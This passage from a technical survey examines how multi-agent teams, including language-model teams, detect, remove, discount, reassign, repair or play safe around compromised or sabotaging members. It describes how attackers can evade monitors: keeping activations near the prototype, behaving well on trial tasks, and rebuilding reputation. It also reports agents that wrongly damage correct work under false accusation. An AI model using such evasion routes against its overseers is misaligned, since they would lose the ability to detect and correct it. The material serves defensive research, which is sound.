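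Higher-stakes tasks need more inspections. If sabotaging a certain kind of task does ten times as much harm, the team has to inspect about a third of those tasks to keep the expected harm at the same level. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't tell which tasks the team will inspect, and that an inspection shows conclusively whether the agent sabotaged the task. If the sabotage looks like an honest mistake, one finding proves little, and the team has to collect statistical evidence again.

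A team can also make its detector's settings unpredictable. The covert attacker in the table needs to know roughly how often false alarms occur. If each observer draws its threshold and slack at random for every episode, the attacker must be as cautious as the strictest settings require or risk an alarm. However, some episodes will then run with settings that are poor at detecting other attacks.

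Operators can add small random signals, called watermarks, to control commands without the attacker knowing the signals. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) combines watermarks with CUSUM. The detector examines the residual together with the latest watermark, so it can catch false measurements whose residuals look normal on their own. When false alarms are rare, the same delay formula applies. The watermark helps by raising the divergence, which the attacker can't bring back down without knowing the signal.

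Watermarking commands works when the attacker falsifies measurements on their way to the operator. It is less useful against a compromised teammate that receives the commands, because that teammate knows the watermark and can respond to it correctly. Detectors that use activations have a similar limit. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* compares an agent's activations with a prototype. An attacker that controls only the text the agent reads can't see those activations, but one that controls the model could train it to keep them close to normal.

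### Limiting the harm of a single step

A team can also reduce what an undetected attacker can achieve. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker that changes the actions of a single controller. They prove that the controller's loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R^*}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor again, $R^*$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\delta$ is the most that replacing one action with another can change the probabilities of the next state. The controller's policy doesn't appear in the formula. Russo and Proutiere take this as a sign that a robust policy may not always exist, which makes detection more important.

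The bound is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the controller can't earn more than 100 in total, and the bound is below 100 only if $\delta$ is under about 0.005, but few useful actions have so little effect. A designer can still lower the bound by reducing $\delta$. A speed limit on a robot, a cap on how far a valve can open in one step, and a rule that an agent can't delete a database alone all do this, whoever controls the agent, though they also slow down honest members.

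An attack limited to small deviations can still be harmful and hard to detect. In a simulation of warehouse stock management, Russo and Proutiere compared an attack restricted to small changes in each order with one restricted to a low divergence. Both did similar harm, but the second took about three times as long to detect.

They also show how to find the least detectable attack that lowers the average reward to a given level. If the system is small and its transition probabilities are known, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. A designer could run it for several policies and choose the one that makes serious harm easiest to detect. For example, if an attacker needs a divergence of only 0.01 to cause a given harm under one policy but 0.1 under another, the delay in the earlier table falls from 367 steps under the first policy to 59 under the second.

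This is closer to a certificate than the reinforcement learning result, but the program minimizes an upper bound on the divergence, so an attacker that randomizes its actions could leave less evidence than the program calculates. The program also models one controller with a full view of the system, and a teammate that sees only part of the situation would need longer to detect the attacker.

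## Responding to a flagged teammate

An alarm gives a team only a probability that the teammate is bad. For the warehouse robot in the east corridor, that probability was 7% after one trip, 36% after two and 80% after three. The team can ignore the suspicion, remove the robot, trust its reports less, give it other work, repair it, or choose plans that are safe even if some member is bad.

### When removal is worth the risk

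Suppose the flagged teammate is bad with probability $p$. Let $C$ be the cost of losing a sound member, and $L$ the loss from keeping a bad member instead of removing it. Removal is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so it costs $(1-p)C$ on average, while keeping the teammate costs $pL$. Removal is cheaper when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

With $C = 10$ and $L = 40$, the threshold is 0.2. At a suspicion of 7%, the expected loss is 9.3 from removing the robot and 2.8 from keeping it, so the team should keep it. After the second trip, the expected loss is 6.4 from removing the robot and 14.4 from keeping it, so the team should remove it.

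The threshold rises when the role is hard to replace and falls when a bad member could do more damage.

| Flagged robot | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many, with spares in the warehouse | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary member | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| The only one that can lift heavy pallets | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The only heavy lifter, with a key to the fuel store | 60 | 400 | 0.13 |

A 7% suspicion therefore justifies removal only in the first case. The rule requires a probability that accounts for how rare bad teammates are, so an anomaly score is not enough. It also compares only two options, so a team that can easily inspect the robot first should do so.

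The loss $L$ can be large in language-model teams. Xie and colleagues found that a planted agent that shifted the question cut the success rate of a team of equals on programming tasks from 84% to 51%. They argue that an attacker can do much less in a team with a coordinator, unless the attacker is the coordinator. A team should therefore act on weaker suspicion of a coordinator than of other members, unless replacing the coordinator would be just as disruptive.

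### Removing the teammate

Tests in *When Agents Go Rogue*, in which the graph detector G-Safeguard removed the agents it flagged, give a rough idea of $C$ and $L$ in practice. The table shows accuracy, the share of right answers. Its last three columns apply the exclusion rule, treating the accuracy after removal as what a team can achieve without the removed agents.

| Questions | No attack | Attack, no defense | Flagged agents removed | C (points) | L (points) | Threshold |
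|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 98.9% | 16.1% | 78.9% | 20.0 | 62.8 | 0.24 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.8% | 9.0% | 63.9% | 18.9 | 54.9 | 0.26 |
| Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 62.1% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 26.6 | 31.1 | 0.46 |

Removal recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on the first two sets but only about half on HotPotQA, where five agents had separate jobs. In one example, a team had to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent identified Tolkien, a second looked up his birthplace and a third worked out the country. Removing the second agent left the third without the birthplace it needed.

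These thresholds are probably too high because G-Safeguard missed some attackers and removed some honest agents. Both errors lower the accuracy after removal, which raises $C$ and reduces $L$. Still, if 1% of responses came from compromised agents, only about one in six AcMAS alarms would be real. That is below all three thresholds, so removing an agent after a single alarm would probably reduce accuracy more than ignoring the alarm.

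Removing a teammate takes much less work when teammates are interchangeable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that discards any response with a warning sign, such as a wrong format, and requests another. If it discards 5% of responses, each step needs 1/0.95, or about 1.05, requests on average. A false alarm adds one request, so the system can reasonably act on very weak evidence.

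Removing a member also cuts the links that run through it. If the four-node ring loses node 2, the other three nodes form a line, and if it then loses node 4, node 1 can no longer reach node 3. Removal can also weaken later detection. A consensus network needs a connectivity of 3 to identify one malicious node, and removing a node can reduce its connectivity from 3 to 2. A team that removes a sound node by mistake may then be unable to identify the malicious one.

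A faulty member may recover, so removal doesn't have to be permanent. *MeshHeal* (2026) studies language-model agents with "gray failures", in which an agent keeps working but less reliably than usual. Its goal is for a team to isolate such an agent quickly, keep it isolated until it recovers and then return it to normal work. Suppose an agent degrades at task 10, the team isolates it at task 13 and it recovers at task 40. The detection delay is three tasks, and the agent should stay isolated through task 39.

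If an isolated agent does no work, the team can't tell whether it has recovered. One solution is to give it trial tasks whose results nobody uses. Suppose the team is 80% sure that an agent is still degraded, and that a degraded agent gets half of the trial tasks right while a healthy one gets 95% right. Five successes in a row lower the probability that the agent is degraded to 14%, below the threshold of 20%. But a saboteur can do the trial tasks properly, so this test can't rule out malice.

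A team can also use removal as a last resort. Müller and colleagues consider an immediate ban too harsh if honest vehicles sometimes misbehave, so their broker lowers a vehicle's trust after a bad report and bans it only in severe cases.

### Giving its reports less weight

In a network that averages values, the other nodes can stay connected to a suspect and give its values less weight. Yemini and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, assume that each node receives a value from every neighbor and an observation between 0 and 1 estimating how likely that neighbor is to be trustworthy. The observations are noisy, so a node has to combine many of them. For example, it can subtract 0.5 from each observation, add up the results for each neighbor, and include only neighbors with a positive total in its average.

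Suppose the observations are independent and average 0.6 for sound neighbors and 0.4 for malicious ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a neighbor's total has the wrong sign after $t$ observations is at most $e^{-0.02t}$. This bound is about 14% after 100 observations and 0.25% after 300.

In the earlier three-node example, the longer the other two nodes wait to exclude the stuck one, the further it pulls their result. If they never exclude it, they end up at its value of 6. If they exclude it after two steps, they stay at 4, and if they ignore it from the start, they settle at 1.5, the average of their own starting values of 0 and 3. A node that collects trust observations before it starts averaging avoids this error but gets its answer later. If the third node is working correctly and the others ignore it by mistake, they settle at 1.5 instead of the correct average of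 3.

Yemini and colleagues prove that trust observations keep the influence of malicious nodes within a calculable bound. Without these observations, malicious nodes that make up more than half of the network's connectivity could move the result to any value. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey, lists similar guarantees for other tasks, such as distributed optimization, where the agents can reach the best solution for the legitimate members. These results describe the final outcome of the calculation, so a designer still has to find out how much task performance a team loses before reaching it.

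Some rules reduce the influence of bad nodes without identifying them. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes one called W-MSR, in which each node ignores the $F$ largest and $F$ smallest values among its neighbors and averages the rest. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses a common version for robots, in which a node drops one of the largest values only if it is above the node's own value, and one of the smallest only if it is below. With $F = 1$, a robot at 5 that receives 2, 4, 6 and 20 drops the 2 and the 20 and, with equal weights, stays at 5. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that such rules need no detection and little computation but require a network structure that may be hard to provide in practice.

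This is because W-MSR also discards honest values. For example, suppose a network has two groups of ten nodes, where each node is connected to everyone in its own group and to one node in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10. With $F = 1$, every node discards the only value that differs from its own, so the groups never agree, even though no node is malicious. The network's connectivity is 10, which is enough to identify four malicious nodes with the exact tests described earlier. Pirani and colleagues give a similar example. When each node may have up to $F$ malicious neighbors, W-MSR needs a stronger property, $(2F+1)$-robustness. In a network with this property, at least one of any two separate groups of nodes contains a node with $2F+1$ or more neighbors outside its group.

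Discounting in language-model teams can be as simple as adding a warning. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some honest agents a misleading passage to read. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43. A one-sentence warning about unreliability recovered up to 0.18 in teams that voted and up to 0.28 in teams that had to reach a consensus. When the passage was true, the warning didn't significantly reduce accuracy in voting teams. This is one of the few responses for which the harm from a false alarm has been measured, and the harm was low. However, these gains are best cases, and the agents who passed on the errors weren't trying to deceive anyone.

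### Giving the work to someone else

A team can also move a suspect to a job where it can do little harm. In the warehouse, suppose the team loses 3 by moving a good robot to sorting empty boxes, because the job wastes its abilities, and a bad robot can do at most 5 in damage there. With $C = 10$ and $L = 40$ for the original job, the average losses are as follows.

| Suspicion | Keep in place | Reassign | Remove |
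|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.8 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 36% | 14.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 32.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Reassigning the robot has the lowest expected loss when suspicion is between about 8% and 58%, and it lets the team keep watching the robot. But a saboteur can use easy work to rebuild its reputation, so sorting boxes well shouldn't be enough for the robot to get its old job back.

In language-model teams, an orchestrator often makes these changes. This is a program that splits a task into steps, assigns them to agents and revises the plan when a step fails. The revision itself can be a weakness, because the plan may depend on the account a bad agent gives of the failure. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, present a system that limits this influence:

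1. An agent that fails chooses the reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner, a language model, never reads the agent's own words.
2. The planner changes the plan using only seven operations. It can rerun a step, reword its instructions, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add or remove steps, and change which results a step receives. Finished steps stay as they are.
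3. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if it follows fixed rules on which tools each agent may use and which agents may receive its output.
4. A gateway blocks every call to a tool or model outside the permissions of the current step.

When a step moves to another agent, the new agent doesn't receive the old one's progress notes, so a bad agent can't use them to mislead its replacement.

Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require replanning. They compared it with Magentic-One, which has no such protection, and ControlValve, an earlier defense that fixes before work begins which agents may act and in what order. They also tested a version of Kaer whose agents describe failures in their own words. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed with honest agents, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

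| Model | Kaer | Kaer, free-text reports | Magentic-One | ControlValve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% / 92% | 74% / 76% | 91% / 35% | 54% / 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% / 88% | 60% / 76% | 79% / 48% | 34% / 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41% / 80% | 51% / 72% | 84% / 50% | 54% / 79% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks with every model, but it completed fewer tasks than the unprotected system. Many of its failures came from the fixed list, which can't be used, for example, to tell the planner where missing data is. The completion rates come from five runs of each task, so gaps of a few points mean little.

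Five of the tasks involved an unreliable agent or tool, so they most directly test how well a team can work around a fault. Kaer completed 92% of these runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 96% for Magentic-One. The figures were 84% and 76% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 44% and 84% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Replanning with restricted feedback therefore worked about as well as unrestricted replanning with the two GPT models.

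Kaer accepts a report of success without checking it. In tests where the malicious agent always reported success, adding a language model to check the output raised the share of attacks blocked from 87% to 97% with both GPT models. These figures don't show how often the team finished the user's task during an attack. An attack could count as blocked even if Kaer gave up without an answer.

### Repairing the teammate

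AcMAS tries to restore a compromised agent instead of removing it. When it flags an agent, it shifts the agent's activation $h$ towards the prototype $\mu$ of healthy runs, and the model writes its response again:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h)$$

The strength $\lambda$ rises linearly from 0 at the detection threshold, an anomaly score of 0.12, to 1 at a score of 0.35. A score of 0.20 gives a strength of (0.20 − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12), or about 0.35. The second response adds about 12% to the model's running time, and only flagged agents need it.

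With this repair, teams under attack correctly answered 98.6% of the CSQA questions, 81.3% of the GSM8K questions and 61.9% of the HotPotQA questions, all within 1.5 points of the results without an attack. When attackers compromised 75% of the agents, repaired teams produced a final output in 82% of tasks, compared with 52% for teams that removed flagged agents.

Part of this advantage comes from AcMAS's more accurate detector. To isolate the effect of the response, the paper also tested the same detector with removal. On HotPotQA, the share of tasks with a final output, right or wrong, fell from 98% to 68%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 5% to 15%. The 68% and 15% are identical to the paper's figures for G-Safeguard, whose detector is much less accurate. This match is surprising because a better detector should let fewer attacks succeed, and it weakens the comparison as evidence.

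At full strength, the repair formula replaces the activation with the prototype, which is the same for every question, and the paper doesn't explain how the response could then still fit the question. Repair also leaves a planted false memory in place. In the Tolkien example, the memory said he was born in England, but the model could have known the right answer from its training. If the false entry had been a customer's account number, the model couldn't have known the right one. If the team has a clean copy of the agent's memory, restoring it would fix this.

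A faulty machine may be able to repair itself using its teammates' observations. In the traffic scheme of Müller and colleagues, a roadside unit with a wrong calibration compares its measurements with those of the other members and calculates new settings. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it estimated its sensor's offset at 0.250 meters on average, which was the true value, and the spread of its measurements at 0.765 meters, when the true value was 0.75. This works only if the other members' measurements are right, and two cars that colluded to report a false position might make a correctly calibrated unit miscalibrate itself.

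Bossens and colleagues describe robot systems that match symptoms to known faults and their repairs. When the symptoms match no known fault, a human operator has to supply the solution.

### Playing safely without naming anyone

A team can choose plans that still work if a member misbehaves, instead of acting against a suspect. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy pallet together, which scores 10 points if both cooperate but loses 20 if one lets go on purpose. They can also carry light loads separately, which scores 6 if both cooperate and 4 if one refuses to work. Carrying separately is the safest choice because it guarantees at least 4 points. But if the probability of a saboteur is $q$, lifting together scores $10 - 30q$ on average and carrying separately scores $6 - 2q$, so the safe plan is better on average only if $q$ is above 1/7, or about 14%.

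Sun and Wang study a learner that looks for the safest plan over many steps. If the attacker sees the team's planned actions before it acts, the best guaranteed value of a state $s$ at step $h$ is

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r + V_{h+1}(s')\right]$$

where $a$ is the planned joint action, $u$ is what the compromised members do instead, $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. In this case a fixed plan for each state and step is enough. If the attacker can't see the current plan, the team may need to choose at random. For example, if a compromised robot can block one of two doors, a team that always uses the same door is always blocked, while a team that picks a door at random gets through half the time.

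The learner never observes $u$, so it can't calculate the minimum directly. Sun and Wang prove that its total shortfall over $K$ episodes, measured under the attacks it experiences, grows roughly in proportion to at most

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. Four times as many episodes halve the bound on the average shortfall. The shortfall against the worst possible attack also includes the response gap. The bound grows quickly with the size of the team. Five members with nine actions each have 59,049 joint actions, which makes the bound 243 times as large as for a single joint action.

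Safe play never wrongly removes a teammate and needs no evidence about individuals. However, it lowers the team's performance even when everyone is honest, by 4 points per trip for the pallet robots, and it lets a saboteur keep its access.

### What a false alarm does to a sound teammate

Telling an agent that it is under suspicion can itself do harm. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents finished, verified work, then blamed that work for a later failure it hadn't caused. The agents couldn't check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 recent models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding evidence that supported their work. A monitor should therefore ask a flagged agent for its evidence instead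 of telling it that it made a mistake, and the team should keep a copy of the work from before the alarm.

The results for Kaer's output check are more reassuring. The check can reject good work by mistake, but with honest agents, the GPT models completed about as many tasks with it as without it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 38 of 70 runs with it and 29 without it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the check caught enough real errors to outweigh any false rejections.

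For most other responses, nobody seems to have separately measured the harm from applying them to sound agents. The accuracy figures for removal combine the loss of compromised agents with the loss of sound ones. *When Agents Go Rogue* doesn't report how well sound agents answer after AcMAS applies its correction to them. The correction starts at zero strength, so a barely flagged agent should change little. But AcMAS flagged every sound agent when a team moved to a new kind of task, and a strong push towards the old prototype might then spoil good answers. Researchers could measure the harm by running a team without an attacker, flagging one sound member at random, applying each response in turn and recording how much performance drops. For removal, that drop would be a direct measurement of $C$.
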